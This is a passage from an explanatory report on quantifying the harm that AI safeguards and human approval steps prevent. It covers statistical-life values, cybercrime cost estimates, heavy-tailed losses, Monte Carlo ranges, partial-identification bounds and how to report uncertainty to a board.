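An analyst who has estimated the probability of the harm still needs c, the consequence value. For a stolen payment, c may be little more than the money the firm can't recover. Most other incidents cause several kinds of loss, and different people bear them.

### Who bears the loss

Suppose an automatic check stops an AI agent from installing malicious software on a retailer's computers. The software would have shut down the ordering system for a week and exposed customers' data. With invented numbers:

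| Part of the loss | Cost to the retailer | Cost to society |
|---|---|---|
| Ransom to the attackers | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Investigation and repair, of which an insurer pays $200,000 | $100,000 | $300,000 |
| Lost profit, of which competitors gain $300,000 | $400,000 | $100,000 |
| Fine from a regulator | $150,000 | $0 |
| Fraud against customers | $0 | $500,000 |
| Total | $750,000 | $1,000,000 |

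The fine is a transfer from the retailer to the government, so it costs society nothing. The ransom is also a transfer, but the table doesn't count the attackers' gain. Counting it would lower society's loss to $900,000. Adding a fall in the retailer's share price would mostly double-count the lost profit and repair bills.

If the yearly chance of this attack is 7 per cent and the check costs $60,000 a year, the check saves the retailer $52,500 a year on average and saves society $70,000. The retailer would lose money on the check, even though the benefit to society exceeds the cost. A regulator who relied on firms' own figures for avoided costs would therefore undervalue mechanisms that mainly protect other people.

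### The value of a statistical life

When an incident can hurt people, an estimate of the harm has to include their suffering as well as the financial costs. FMCSA, the US agency that regulates lorries and buses, does this in its *Crash Cost Methodology 2025* (2025). It adds up medical expenses, lost productivity and legal costs, then adds an amount for lost quality of life, calculated as a fraction of the value of a statistical life.

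*Mortality Risk Valuation*, a guide from the US Environmental Protection Agency, explains the value of a statistical life with an example. Suppose 100,000 people would pay an average of $100 each to reduce their own risk of dying in the next year by 1 in 100,000. That reduction would prevent one death among them on average, and together they would pay $10 million for it. The value of a statistical life is then $10 million. It is not what anyone would pay to save a particular person from certain death.

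Economists infer how much people value reducing risk from wages, purchases and surveys. If a job with an extra 1-in-10,000 yearly risk of death pays $1,400 more a year than a similar but safer job, the implied value of preventing one death is $14 million. Purchases of smoke detectors and car safety features provide similar evidence, and researchers also survey people about what they would pay to reduce a risk.

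The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), updated in March 2026, now gives a value of $14.2 million per statistical life. *HHS Standard Values for Regulatory Analysis, 2026* (Kearsley, 2026) gives $14.1 million for the Department of Health and Human Services, with a low estimate of $6.6 million and a high one of $21.5 million. The closeness of the two figures is weaker evidence that they are accurate than it appears, because both departments started from about $9 million in 2012 or 2013 and have since adjusted for inflation and rising incomes, so neither figure reflects much recent research.

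Other official values are lower. The OECD's *Recommended VSL estimates for policy analysis*, which draws on studies from 2009 to 2023, recommends $8.5 million for the United States in 2022 dollars, compared with the Department of Transportation's $12.5 million for that year. Its figure for the whole world is $2.7 million, because people in poorer countries can pay less. *Value of statistical life* (2026), from Australia's Office of Impact Analysis, uses 5.87 million Australian dollars.

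The choice of value per life matters for AI because some of the feared harms would cross borders. The survey of biosecurity experts implied that, under its assumptions, safeguards would prevent at least 850 expected deaths a year. Preventing 850 deaths is worth $12 billion at the American value and $2.3 billion at the OECD's global value.

### Objections to the value

Wages may be poor evidence of how people value their lives. A commenter on *The myth of wage compensation for hazardous work rears its ugly head* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, accepts that risky work pays more but sees no reason to think the extra pay reflects what workers believe their lives are worth. Someone with few other job offers may accept a dangerous job for little extra pay.

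Willingness to pay also depends on income. American agencies avoid valuing poor people's lives less by using one value for everyone in the country. Sunstein's *Inequality and the Value of a Statistical Life* describes the dispute over this practice. Supporters say that it treats harm to poor people as seriously as harm to rich people. Critics reply that poor people may end up paying more for safety than they think it is worth. The critics' argument is strongest when the people protected bear the cost, for example through higher prices, and has little force when an AI developer's shareholders pay to protect strangers.

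The philosopher Broome, in *The Value of Life in the Social Cost of Carbon*, objects to adding up what people would pay without adjusting for differences in their incomes. The usual defence is that a policy is an improvement if those who gain could compensate those who lose, even if they never do. Broome says that economists discredited this criterion 70 years ago, and that nobody can avoid comparing one person's wellbeing with another's. Waisman (2025), in *Environmental Risks of Premature Death*, raises the related problem that one group may face a risk of death so that another can benefit. For example, people who live on shellfish from a river that a meat-processing plant pollutes may never eat the plant's products. The victims of an attack planned with an AI model could be in the same position.

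Another dispute is whether to value a child's life more highly than an adult's. In 2024 the US Consumer Product Safety Commission issued guidance for testing how its results changed if a child's life was valued at about $26 million, twice the value for an adult. It withdrew the guidance in February 2026 and said that the evidence came from only four studies, that the value would halve on a person's 18th birthday, and that the doubling could look like a way of inflating benefits (Federal Register, 2026). An analyst who used the doubled value for a safeguard that protects teenagers from a chatbot would invite the same suspicion, so it would be better to report how many of the people protected are children.

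### Privacy, discrimination, rights and trust

No comparable value exists for most harms to people's rights. Suppose an audit stops a company from using an AI hiring tool that would have wrongly rejected 400 qualified women. If each would have lost $5,000 in wages before finding another job, the analyst could report $2 million of harm prevented. But other applicants would have earned those wages instead, and by the reasoning we applied to the retailer's lost profit, much of the $2 million is not a loss to society. The calculation also gives almost no weight to the discrimination itself, and it would make the same discrimination look worse in a better-paid profession.

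A panel could instead rate the harm at, say, 7 out of 10. Ratings are quick to produce and let an organisation rank very different harms. But a reader can't tell from a 7 whether the tool would have rejected 400 women or 40,000, and another panel might give the same harm a 5.

The analyst could also report the harm in its natural unit, as 400 qualified women wrongly rejected. A reader can't add this to 12,000 exposed medical records, or compare either number with the cost of the audit. Natural units should still come first, with a price or rating beside them where someone needs one. A reader can apply a different price to the number of people later, but can't work out what would have happened from "$2 million" or "7".

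Some legal scholars think that measuring the value of a fundamental right is a contradiction in terms. Gasiola and colleagues disagree, but they point out that the EU's AI Act weighs harm to rights against the purpose of the system. For example, the Act bans AI that infers workers' emotions except for medical or safety reasons, so a company would not be able to work out which rule applies from the severity of the harm alone. They also warn of "risk hacking", in which companies that are allowed to choose their own method pick one that puts their system in a less regulated class.

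Public trust is even harder to value, because it may have no natural unit. A regulator could track the share of people who say they trust online banking, but could rarely attribute a change in that share to one incident. Hoffmann (2025), in *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, notes that many harms, such as the effect of AI companions on human relationships, never appear as separate incidents. Hoffmann also finds that the news-based AI Incident Database over-represents cases that attract attention. The average severity in such records would probably be a poor guide to the severity of the incidents that a mechanism prevents.

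### Why severity scores can't be multiplied

A score on a scale of 1 to 10 puts harms in order but says nothing about the distance between them. Multiplying it by a probability assumes that a harm rated 10 is exactly ten times as bad as one rated 1. Injury values show how wrong such an assumption can be. *Value of Statistical Life 2009 Dollars*, an American guidance note on transport safety, lists these costs for a standard five-level injury scale:

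| Injury level | Cost in 2009 dollars | Multiple of level 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $17,500 | 1 |
| 2 | $275,908 | 16 |
| 3 | $510,240 | 29 |
| 4 | $1,268,308 | 72 |
| 5 | $4,220,635 | 241 |

Suppose one safeguard removes a 60 per cent chance of a level 1 injury and another removes a 10 per cent chance of a level 5 injury. Multiplying each chance by the injury's level gives 0.6 and 0.5, so the safeguard against minor injuries looks better. In money, that safeguard is worth $10,500 and the other about $422,000, or 40 times as much. The organisation could fix the error by giving every level a dollar value, as this note does, but then it would not have avoided pricing the harms.

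### The yearly cost of cybercrime

Even when a harm is measured in money, the choice of data can change the estimate severalfold. *Global Cybercrime Damages* (Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti, 2026), from the research organisation GovAI, reviews 27 estimates of the cost of cybercrime, then builds its own from three kinds of evidence to provide a baseline for judging how much harm AI might add.

| Cost | Evidence | Yearly estimate |
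|---|---|---|
| Money taken from individuals | US survey of about 10,000 adults in 2020 | $200 billion |
| Businesses' losses and response costs | UK government survey of 2,180 businesses | $200 billion |
| Defence | Market researchers' estimates of security spending | $100 billion |

The total is $500 billion, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion. It leaves out stolen intellectual property, damaged reputations, psychological trauma, lost trust and harm to national security. Lukosiute and colleagues say some of these unmeasured costs may well exceed the ones they counted.

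The business figure starts from an average cost of $726 per British business, which covers only the worst incident of the year. To get a world total, Lukosiute and colleagues multiplied this by 3 to allow for other incidents, by 1.4 million businesses, by 1.8 to include the public sector, and by 32 to scale from the British economy to the world's. The 3 is a guess. Counting only the worst incident would give about $60 billion. The survey suggests that a business with any breach has about 20 attacks a year, and treating them all as equally costly would give $1.2 trillion. The average is also uncertain, because fewer than 80 large businesses gave cost data and one giant employer could change it substantially.

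The figure for individuals depends heavily on one percentage. The American survey covered six types of crime, so Lukosiute and colleagues had to divide by the share of all cybercrime that those six represent. They list this share as 14 per cent for 2024, but their printed calculation uses the 2019 share, 30 per cent. Using 14 per cent would raise the figure for individuals from $207 billion to $444 billion, and the total from about $500 billion to about $740 billion.

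Even $740 billion is far below some widely repeated numbers. The security company eSentire put the cost for 2024 at $9.5 trillion without publishing a method. A 2018 study by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, produced estimates from $275 billion for direct costs alone to $22.5 trillion for all costs, about 22 per cent of the world's economic output. Two of its three models calculated what attacks could destroy without accounting for how likely the attacks were. The third applied losses from about 900 unusually serious incidents to whole industries. Estimates based on complaints to the FBI are closer to GovAI's, ranging from $70 billion if victims report 90 per cent of cybercrime to $630 billion if they report 10 per cent.

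Suppose a safeguard on AI models prevents 1 per cent of the world's cybercrime losses. GovAI's central estimate of $500 billion a year includes $400 billion in losses, so the safeguard would save $4 billion a year. The other $100 billion is defence spending, which firms would probably continue. An analyst who started from eSentire's figure of $9.5 trillion would put the saving at $95 billion.

### Heavy tails

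Losses have a heavy tail when rare, very large events make up much of the average. In the American survey, about 1 per cent of people lost money to bank or card fraud, and their losses made up 78 per cent of the average loss per person.

The Pareto distribution is a common model of such losses. If m is the smallest possible loss, the probability that a loss exceeds x is (m/x)<sup>a</sup>, where a smaller exponent a means a heavier tail. The mean is

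m × a / (a − 1)

when a is above 1, and infinite when a is 1 or less. With a minimum loss of $1 million:

| Exponent a | Median loss | Chance of a loss above $100 million | Mean loss | Mean if no loss can exceed $1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | $1.6 million | 0.1% | $3 million | $2.9 million |
| 1.1 | $1.9 million | 0.6% | $11 million | $6.0 million |
| 1.05 | $1.9 million | 0.8% | $21 million | $6.8 million |
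| 1 | $2.0 million | 1.0% | Infinite | $7.9 million |

The typical incident hardly changes from row to row, but the mean rises sevenfold as the exponent falls from 1.5 to 1.05. We can't tell from incident records which row is right. An estimate of the exponent a from n incidents has a standard error of about a/√n, so 100 incidents with an estimated exponent of 1.1 are consistent with anything from about 0.9 to 1.3. The mean could then be anywhere from about $4 million to infinite. Distinguishing 1.05 from 1.1 with reasonable confidence would take about 2,000 incidents, all from the same distribution.

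Averaging past losses doesn't avoid the problem. With an exponent of 1.1, losses above $100 million make up 63 per cent of the mean, yet there is about a 53 per cent chance that none of 100 incidents is that large. An organisation with no losses that large on record would probably underestimate its average loss by a wide margin.

The worst AI incidents may lie even further outside the record. GovAI's *Threat Modeling* page summarises a July 2026 report by Matthew van der Merwe on catastrophic cyberattacks against the American power grid. Such an attack would have to black out about 100 million people for roughly a week, which is about 10,000 times the disruption of any recorded cyberattack on a grid. Carpenter and colleagues call inferring future risks only from past ones the "Lucretius problem". An analyst who fits a curve to small incidents could avoid this problem only by assuming that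 the same pattern continues up to incidents 10,000 times as large as any on record.

### Valuing catastrophes

One response is to cap the loss. The means in the Pareto table range from $3 million to infinity without a cap, but only from $2.9 million to $7.9 million with a cap of $1 billion (last column). That cap is right for an insurer whose policy pays at most $1 billion, or for a company that would go bankrupt at that point, because neither can lose more. It is much harder to justify for a government, since the public would still suffer the harm above the cap. The mean also depends on the cap chosen. At an exponent of 1.1, raising the cap from $1 billion to $1 trillion increases the mean from $6.0 million to $8.5 million.

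Governments would usually do better to report catastrophes separately from smaller incidents. A regulator could give the expected yearly savings from preventing incidents that would each cost less than $1 billion, then state the estimated reduction in the probability of anything larger and the number of deaths it might cause. This keeps a speculative figure for catastrophes from outweighing the better-measured losses, and shows readers how much of the case for a mechanism rests on events that have never happened. But readers then have to weigh the two parts themselves, and a busy official may look only at the dollar figure.

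There is a good case for giving no monetary figure for the very worst outcomes. The value of a statistical life comes from choices about small risks, and the EPA says its rules typically change a person's yearly risk of death by no more than 1 in 1,000. At the OECD's global value, the deaths of all 8 billion people would come to about $22,000 trillion, some 200 times the world's yearly output. Nobody could pay that, so it can't measure what people are willing to pay. The figure also leaves out everyone who would have been born later.

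But when a harm has no stated value, someone adding up costs and benefits can easily count it as zero. The Daily Beast's *Trump Goon Issues Jaw-Dropping Insult to Value of Human Life* (2026) reports that critics raised a similar worry in January 2026, when the EPA stopped putting a monetary value on lives saved from two major air pollutants. Spending decisions also imply a value, even if nobody states one. A government that rejects a $10 billion safeguard against a 1-in-10,000 chance of human extinction, solely because of its cost, is treating extinction as a loss of less than $100 trillion. An analyst who declines to price a catastrophe should still report its probability and the number of people it would kill, so that officials know the risk when they decide.

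## Combining probabilities and values into a range

An estimate that multiplies several uncertain numbers depends heavily on how the analyst combines them. In this invented example, a company requires an employee to approve certain actions by its AI agents, such as changing a contract or deleting customer records. In one year the employee stops 200 actions. To estimate the harm prevented, an analyst multiplies 200 by three inputs:

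| Input | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Share of stopped actions that were real errors | 5% | 40% |
| Chance that nothing later would have caught an error | 10% | 50% |
| Average loss per uncaught error | $1,000 | $400,000 |

Each pair of figures is a 90 per cent interval, so the true value has a 5 per cent chance of being below the low figure and a 5 per cent chance of being above the high one. We assume for now that the inputs are independent, meaning that learning the true value of one would not change the analyst's estimates of the others.

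The analyst also has to choose a distribution for each input, which sets how likely values are inside and outside the interval. We use the lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of a quantity follows the bell curve. A lognormal quantity is never negative, and it is as likely to be more than double its median as less than half. This suits numbers that people know only to within a factor, such as a loss of $20,000 give or take a factor of 20. The median is the square root of the product of the low and high figures, which gives 14 per cent, 22 per cent and $20,000 for the three inputs.

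| Calculation | Harm prevented |
|---|---|
| Median | $126,000 |
| Mean | $914,000 |
| Product of the intervals' midpoints | $2.7 million |
| 90 per cent range | $4,800 to $3.3 million |
| Product of all the lows, and of all the highs | $1,000 to $16 million |

### Three point estimates from the same inputs

An analyst could report any of the first three figures as the harm prevented, although the largest is 21 times the smallest. The midpoints are the worst choice, although they look neutral. The average loss has only about a 10 per cent chance of being as high as $200,500, the midpoint between $1,000 and $400,000. The product of the midpoints is higher than 94 per cent of the possible results.

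If the inputs are independent, multiplying the three lows together and the three highs together gives too wide a range, because three unusual values rarely coincide. The chance that all three inputs are below their low figures is 0.05<sup>3</sup>, or 1 in 8,000. The resulting range, $1,000 to $16 million, has a 98.5 per cent chance of containing the true value, so it is wider than a 90 per cent range.

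A published estimate may give no range. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* describes a hypothetical lender that processes 1,000 credit applications a month. Three per cent involve a failure, each harmful failure costs $50,000, and human review cuts the chance that a failure does harm from 85 to 15 per cent. Review therefore saves $1.05 million a month. If a harmful failure could cost between $10,000 and $250,000, the monthly saving could be between $210,000 and $5.25 million, even if the other inputs were known exactly.

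A conventional margin of error would not help much. *The Risk-Adjusted Intelligence Dividend* (Huwyler, 2025) recommends margins of 20 to 30 per cent for early projections of an AI project's benefits, which may be reasonable for staff time saved. In the approval example, however, a margin of 30 per cent on either side of the median has only about a one in eight chance of including the true value.

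Point estimates can also hide the possibility that a mechanism prevented nothing. *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, 2018) illustrates the problem with a simplified example about why nobody has found alien civilisations. The chance that a civilisation arises around a star is the product of nine factors, each equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 0.2. Multiplying nine midpoints of 0.1 gives one in a billion, or an expected 100 civilisations in a galaxy of 100 billion stars. That average is correct, but treating one in a billion as certain would put the chance of an empty galaxy below 1 in 10<sup>43</sup>. When each factor is instead drawn at random from its full range, about 21 per cent of galaxies are empty.

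The approval step has a milder version of this problem. Using the midpoints, we estimate that the employee stopped 13.5 errors that nothing else would have caught. The chance that there were no such errors is about one in a million if we use the midpoints, but about 3 per cent if we use the full distributions.

### Monte Carlo simulation

Lognormal inputs are convenient because an analyst can combine them with a calculator. The spread of each input on the log scale is

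s = ln(high / low) / 3.29

where 3.29 is the width of a 90 per cent interval in standard deviations. The squares of the spreads, called variances, add up when the inputs are independent. Here they are 0.40, 0.24 and 3.32, for a total of 3.96, so the spread of the result is 1.99. The mean is the median times e<sup>3.96/2</sup>, or about 7.2 times the median.

Most estimates are too complicated for this shortcut. One input may have a fixed maximum, or an attacker may have two ways past a safeguard. Monte Carlo simulation works for almost any model, and replaces the formula with repeated random trials:

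1. Choose a distribution for each input, and specify how the inputs are related.
2. Have a computer draw one random value for each input.
3. Put those values into the model and record the result.
4. Repeat thousands of times.
5. Sort the results. The middle one is the median, their average is the mean, and the 90 per cent range runs from the 5th percentile to the 95th.

Four draws for the approval step might look like this:

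| Real errors | Uncaught | Average loss | Harm prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 33% | $3,200 | $21,000 |
| 22% | 18% | $46,000 | $364,000 |
| 9% | 27% | $9,000 | $44,000 |
| 14% | 41% | $310,000 | $3.6 million |

The average of these four results is about $1 million, almost all of it from the last draw. Because a few draws have so much influence, estimating the mean precisely takes many draws. Its standard error is about $207,000 after 1,000 draws and $21,000 after 100,000.

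Running more draws in a Monte Carlo simulation reduces its random error but adds no information about how much harm an uncaught error causes. Touzet and colleagues' claim that such simulation can compensate for a lack of data about AI is therefore true only in a limited sense. The Analysts Uncertainty Toolkit's *Understanding and measuring uncertainty*, which is guidance for British government analysts, requires anyone using such methods to be able to put numbers on every significant source of uncertainty and on the correlations between them.

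Readers also need to know that the simulated range in this example describes uncertainty about the expected harm, which arises from the analyst's uncertainty about the three inputs. The harm in a particular year would vary further by luck. If 5 per cent of the stopped actions were real errors and 10 per cent of those would have gone uncaught, we would expect one uncaught error, but there would be a 37 per cent chance of none. Murray and colleagues likewise simulate only uncertainty about the inputs to their cyberattack models. They mention a two-level method that separates this uncertainty from luck, but leave it out to keep the models simple. In that method, an outer loop draws the inputs and an inner loop simulates what happens given those inputs.

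### Mean or median

The mean exceeds the median when very large results pull it up. The US Government Accountability Office's *Conducting a Cost Risk and Uncertainty Analysis* notes that this is usual for the cost of public programmes because overruns are more likely than savings. It advises estimators to state where their point estimate falls in the distribution. For the approval step, the true value has a 16 per cent chance of being above the mean of $914,000.

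The mean is still the right figure for estimating totals. An insurer covering 1,000 such companies would expect their approval steps to save it about $914 million, and multiplying the median by 1,000 would give a total that is far too low. The expected loss in the formulas for prevented harm is also a mean. However, about 63 per cent of the mean saving comes from the 5 per cent of results above $3.3 million, the part of the distribution the company knows least about.

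The mean can also fall just because the analyst learns more. Suppose the company studies its past errors and narrows the interval for the average loss to between $5,000 and $80,000. The median loss stays at $20,000 and the median harm prevented at $126,000, but the mean harm prevented falls from $914,000 to $248,000 because very large losses look much less likely. This would give a department that wanted to justify its approval step a reason not to do the study.

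This affected Murray and colleagues' AI risk model, in which two of nine cyberattack scenarios appeared less dangerous when attackers had the best AI of late 2025. The language model standing in for human experts predicted that AI tools would hinder skilled attackers. It also often gave narrower, more symmetric intervals for attacks with AI than for attacks without it, which lowered the mean. An analyst who compares two means should check whether the medians moved in the same direction.

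Multiplying experts' best guesses is especially misleading when the distributions are this wide. Experts tend to give the most likely value as their best guess, and the most likely value of the average loss here is about $700, while the median is $20,000. Analysts should use a best guess only to help fit a distribution, then calculate the mean or median from that distribution.

### Which input matters most

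Sensitivity analysis measures how much each input contributes to the uncertainty of the result. With independent lognormal inputs, an analyst can divide each input's log-scale variance by the total:

| Input | Share of variance | 90 per cent range if the input were known to equal its median |
|---|---|---|
| Real errors | 10% | $5,700 to $2.8 million |
| Chance uncaught | 6% | $5,300 to $3.0 million |
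| Average loss | 84% | $34,000 to $471,000 |

The loss figure matters so much because its high end is 400 times its low end, compared with 8 times and 5 times for the two percentages. Even if the company knew both percentages exactly, the range would still be $6,300 to $2.5 million. If the employee spent weeks re-examining the 200 stopped actions to see which were real errors, the estimate would barely improve. Tracing what earlier uncaught errors cost would help more.

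Some models have no dominant input. Murray and colleagues measured how much the distribution of total risk changed when they fixed each of their four main factors: the number of attackers, the number of attempts, the chance of success and the damage. No single factor explained the uncertainty, and all four contributed to a similar degree. With such a model, an organisation has to improve several estimates before the range narrows much.

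A sensitivity analysis covers only the inputs in the model, so it can't show that the analyst should have used a different baseline. It will also make an input look unimportant if the analyst gave that input too narrow an interval.

### Inputs that move together

The inputs may not be independent. If the company's later checks are weaker than the analyst thinks, more errors would go uncaught, and each might run longer and cost more before anyone noticed. That would make the chance of an error going uncaught positively correlated with the average loss. The correlation could also be negative, if strong checks catch all the cheap errors and miss only a few expensive ones.

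| Correlation between the two inputs, on the log scale | 90 per cent range | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | $7,100 to $2.3 million | $586,000 |
| 0 | $4,800 to $3.3 million | $914,000 |
| 0.5 | $3,400 to $4.7 million | $1.4 million |

The median is $126,000 in every row. If all three inputs were perfectly correlated, the 90 per cent range would be $1,000 to $16 million, the same range produced by multiplying the three lows together and the three highs together. That method therefore makes sense only if the inputs always reach their extremes together.

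An analyst can include such a relationship by simulating its cause. The computer first draws the quality of the later checks, then draws the other inputs from distributions that depend on it. When the analyst suspects a relationship but can't identify a cause, a function called a copula can link the draws without changing any input's own distribution. Murray and colleagues describe both methods but did not use copulas in their cyberattack models. They also did not model the likely correlation between the chance that an attack succeeds and the number of people who attempt it, and this omission probably makes their ranges too narrow.

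A more serious mistake is to treat uncertainty shared by all 200 actions as if it were independent for each one. Suppose the analyst simulates each stopped action separately, with fresh draws of all three inputs, and adds up the results. The mean is still $914,000, but the standard deviation falls from $6.5 million to about $460,000, because high draws for some actions offset low draws for others. The estimate now looks quite precise, even though the analyst has no new information. If the analyst has misjudged the average cost of an error, the mistake applies to all 200 actions. The simulation should draw each shared input once per trial and use it for every action.

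### What the range leaves out

The range from $4,800 to $3.3 million has a 90 per cent chance of containing the true value only if the model is right. If, without the approval step, the company would have installed an automatic check that stops 60 per cent of the same errors, every figure falls by 60 per cent, to a median of $51,000 and a range of $1,900 to $1.3 million. The original range could not reflect this possibility because every draw in the simulation used the same baseline.

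Omitting a rare but severe scenario, by contrast, can lower the mean much more than the median. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that one of the stopped actions would have set off a failure costing $50 million, for example by deleting the backups of a major customer. Adding this possibility raises the mean from $914,000 to $1.4 million, while the median rises only to about $130,000. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that networks like theirs normally include a "leak" term for unmodelled routes to harm, but they set it to zero for simplicity.

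The choice of distribution can matter just as much. Murray and colleagues use distributions with fixed limits, which rule out impossible values. This helps with percentages, because each of our lognormal inputs has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of exceeding 100 per cent. For losses, though, a fixed maximum excludes the extreme cases that may matter most. If the average loss could never exceed $400,000, the mean harm prevented would be $567,000. If it had a heavier tail above $400,000 (a Pareto distribution with an exponent of 1.1), the mean would be $2.3 million. The median is $126,000 in both cases. Murray and colleagues say their method probably underestimates total risk when losses have heavy tails, and they recommend modelling extreme losses separately.

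The intervals may be too narrow. According to GAO's *Cost Risk Analysis Data and Methods*, the range between the lowest and highest values that experts give has covered only 60 to 85 per cent of possible outcomes. If the interval for the average loss has a 70 per cent chance of containing the true value, rather than 90, the 90 per cent range for the harm prevented widens to between $900 and $18 million, and the mean rises to about $11 million. Modest overconfidence about this one input would therefore change the mean more than any of the other errors we have considered.

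### Several models side by side

An analyst who can't tell which model is right can report the results of each:

| Model | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Original | $126,000 | $914,000 |
| Automatic check in the baseline | $51,000 | $366,000 |
| Heavier tail for losses | $126,000 | $2.3 million |
| 1 per cent chance of a $50 million failure | $130,000 | $1.4 million |

Averaging the four means would give $1.2 million and hide the sixfold difference between the lowest and the highest. It would also treat the models as equally likely, but the choice between the first two depends on what the company would have done without the approval step, which the company may be able to establish.

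Climate scientists face a similar choice. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, notes that several dozen groups run climate models and that nobody has been able to identify the best one. Researchers usually combine the results into a single projection. One common justification is that the average of the models has matched past climate better than the individual models did on average. Manski replies that algebra alone may explain this. If the true value is 10 and two models predict 8 and 14, their squared errors are 4 and 16, which average 10. The average prediction is 11, with a squared error of only 1. The squared error of the average prediction can never exceed the average squared error of the models, however poor the models are. Manski and two colleagues have therefore proposed keeping all the credible models and treating each as possibly correct.

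A weakness of this approach is that somebody must decide which models are credible. An analyst could include only models that give similar answers, or add an absurd one to make the range look too wide to be useful. Four models also can't represent every possibility, so the true value could fall outside the range.

### Reporting only what the assumptions imply

Probability bounds avoid some of these choices. Suppose the analyst trusts the three 90 per cent intervals but not the lognormal distributions or the assumption of independence. Each input has a 10 per cent chance of being outside its interval, so the chance that at least one is outside is at most 30 per cent. The harm prevented therefore has at least a 70 per cent chance of being between $1,000 and $16 million, whatever the shapes of the distributions and however the inputs are related. The chance was 98.5 per cent when the inputs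 were assumed to be independent and lognormal. Manski traces this reasoning to George Boole in 1854. More elaborate methods can carry intervals of probability through a whole model, but Murray and colleagues caution that they can require a lot of computing.

In Manski's approach, called partial identification, the analyst starts with the data and the weakest assumptions available, and works out every answer consistent with them. Manski's "Law of Decreasing Credibility" holds that stronger assumptions make conclusions less credible, so the analyst adds them one at a time and shows how each one changes the range of answers. *Bounding Causal Effects and Counterfactuals* (2025) recommends the same procedure because it makes the assumptions transparent.

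Suppose the company's agents proposed 10,000 actions during the year, of which the employee approved 9,800 and stopped 200. Fifty of the approved actions caused losses. Without the approval step, the share of actions causing losses would have been

(50 + k) / 10,000

where k is the number of stopped actions that would have caused a loss. The records reveal nothing about k except that it is between 0 and 200, so the share is between 0.5 and 2.5 per cent. The width of this interval, 2 percentage points, is the share of actions that the employee stopped. This is an example of a general result in Manski's work. When an outcome must lie between 0 and 1, the bounds on its average are as far apart as the share of cases in which nobody could observe it. Recording more actions of the same kind doesn't narrow them.

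If an outcome has no maximum, the data alone give no upper bound at all. A bound in dollars therefore requires a limit on the loss from each action, which the company might get from the agents' spending permissions. With invented assumptions, the bounds tighten as follows:

| Assumption added | Harm prevented |
|---|---|
| No stopped action could have cost more than $500,000 | $0 to $100 million |
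| Exactly 20 of the 200 were real errors, and the rest were harmless | $0 to $10 million |
| Later checks would have caught at least half of the errors | $0 to $5 million |
| At least 10 per cent would have gone uncaught, at an average cost of $1,000 or more | $2,000 to $5 million |

The first three assumptions lower the upper bound but leave the lower bound at zero. To show that the approval step prevented any harm, the company has to establish that some errors would have got past everything else. A test of the later checks could establish this, but an audit of the stopped actions can't, however thorough.

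Many researchers consider bounds this wide useless. Manski recounts that the statistician William Cochran helped propose a similarly cautious treatment of missing survey answers in 1954, but later played it down because the resulting errors were too large to be useful. Manski responds that wide bounds honestly show how little the evidence supports. Manski (2025), in *Econometrics for Credible Policy Choice under Uncertainty*, also criticises researchers who avoid wide bounds by estimating something else they can measure more precisely. A company does this when it reports 200 stopped actions instead of the harm they would have caused. The critics are right that a board can do little with "$0 to $100 million", but the board can see from the table which assumption produces each reduction and ask for evidence for that assumption. The lognormal range is narrower mainly because it relies on more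 assumptions, so an analyst who reports it should also give the bounds.

Comparing groups can narrow the bounds without a guess about any individual action. Manski gives the example of three doctors whose patients have survival rates somewhere between 40 and 70 per cent, 20 and 60 per cent, and 50 and 100 per cent. If the true rate is the same for all three groups, it must lie between 50 and 60 per cent, because only those values fall within all three ranges.

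A company could apply this to two employees who approve actions, as long as it assigns the actions at random. Suppose the second employee also receives 10,000 actions but stops only 40, and 62 of the approved ones cause losses. Without any approval step, between 62 and 102 of this employee's actions would have caused losses. The first employee's actions were similar, so about the same number would have caused losses, and 50 did. The first employee therefore prevented between 12 and 52 losses, rather than between 0 and 200. With counts this small, a difference of 12 could easily be due to chance. Recording more actions would reduce that problem, but not the uncertainty about what the stopped actions would have done.

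## Reporting ranges and making decisions with them

The company with the approval step now estimates that the step prevented between $4,800 and $3.3 million of harm in a year, with a median of $126,000 and a mean of $914,000. Its board has to decide whether to keep paying for the step. The board members didn't build the model, so they need a report that lets them check where the numbers came from.

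### Contents of a usable report

The report should begin with the mechanism and the baseline scenario, because every later figure depends on them. In this case the comparison is with a company that has no approval step but keeps all its later checks. Each input then needs a source beside it, so that readers can tell measurements from opinions. With invented sources, the list might look like this:

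| Input | 90 per cent interval | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Share of stopped actions that were real errors | 5% to 40% | Staff re-examined 12 stopped actions and found two real errors |
| Chance that nothing later would have caught an error | 10% to 50% | Judgement of the two engineers who run the later checks |
| Average loss per uncaught error | $1,000 to $400,000 | Five past incidents and the finance director's judgement |

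The analyst should name the input that most affects the result, which here is the average loss. A sceptical board member can then ask about the five incidents instead of arguing about the engineers' judgement, which has little effect.

The report also has to state that this range is a probability interval, since readers could mistake its ends for hard limits. Even a familiar probability can be ambiguous. Gasiola and colleagues give the example of a 40 per cent chance of rain, which could mean that it rained at some point on 40 per cent of similar past days, or something else.

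A list of what the analyst left out is more useful if it gives the direction of each omission. Leaving out customers' losses makes the estimate too low, while leaving out the cost of delaying legitimate actions makes the net benefit look too high. The list will never be complete, because it can't include the unimagined harms that Carpenter and colleagues warn about. Finally, the analyst should name the facts that would change the answer. A short statement can cover all of this:

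> In 2026 an employee stopped 200 actions by our AI agents. We estimate that this saved the company about $130,000, compared with having the same later checks but no approval step. If our model is right, there is a 90 per cent probability that the true figure is between $5,000 and $3.3 million. The mean is about $900,000, because a small chance of very expensive errors raises it. Most of the uncertainty comes from the average cost of an error, which we estimated from five past incidents and our finance director's judgement. The other two inputs come from a check of 12 stopped actions and from our engineers' judgement. We left out losses to customers, which would raise the estimate, and the cost of delaying legitimate actions, which would lower the net benefit. If we would otherwise have installed an automatic check that stops 60 per cent of the same errors, the estimate falls to about $50,000.

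The statement rounds its figures because the model's exact median, $126,491, would suggest that the company knows the answer to the nearest dollar.

### The case against a single number

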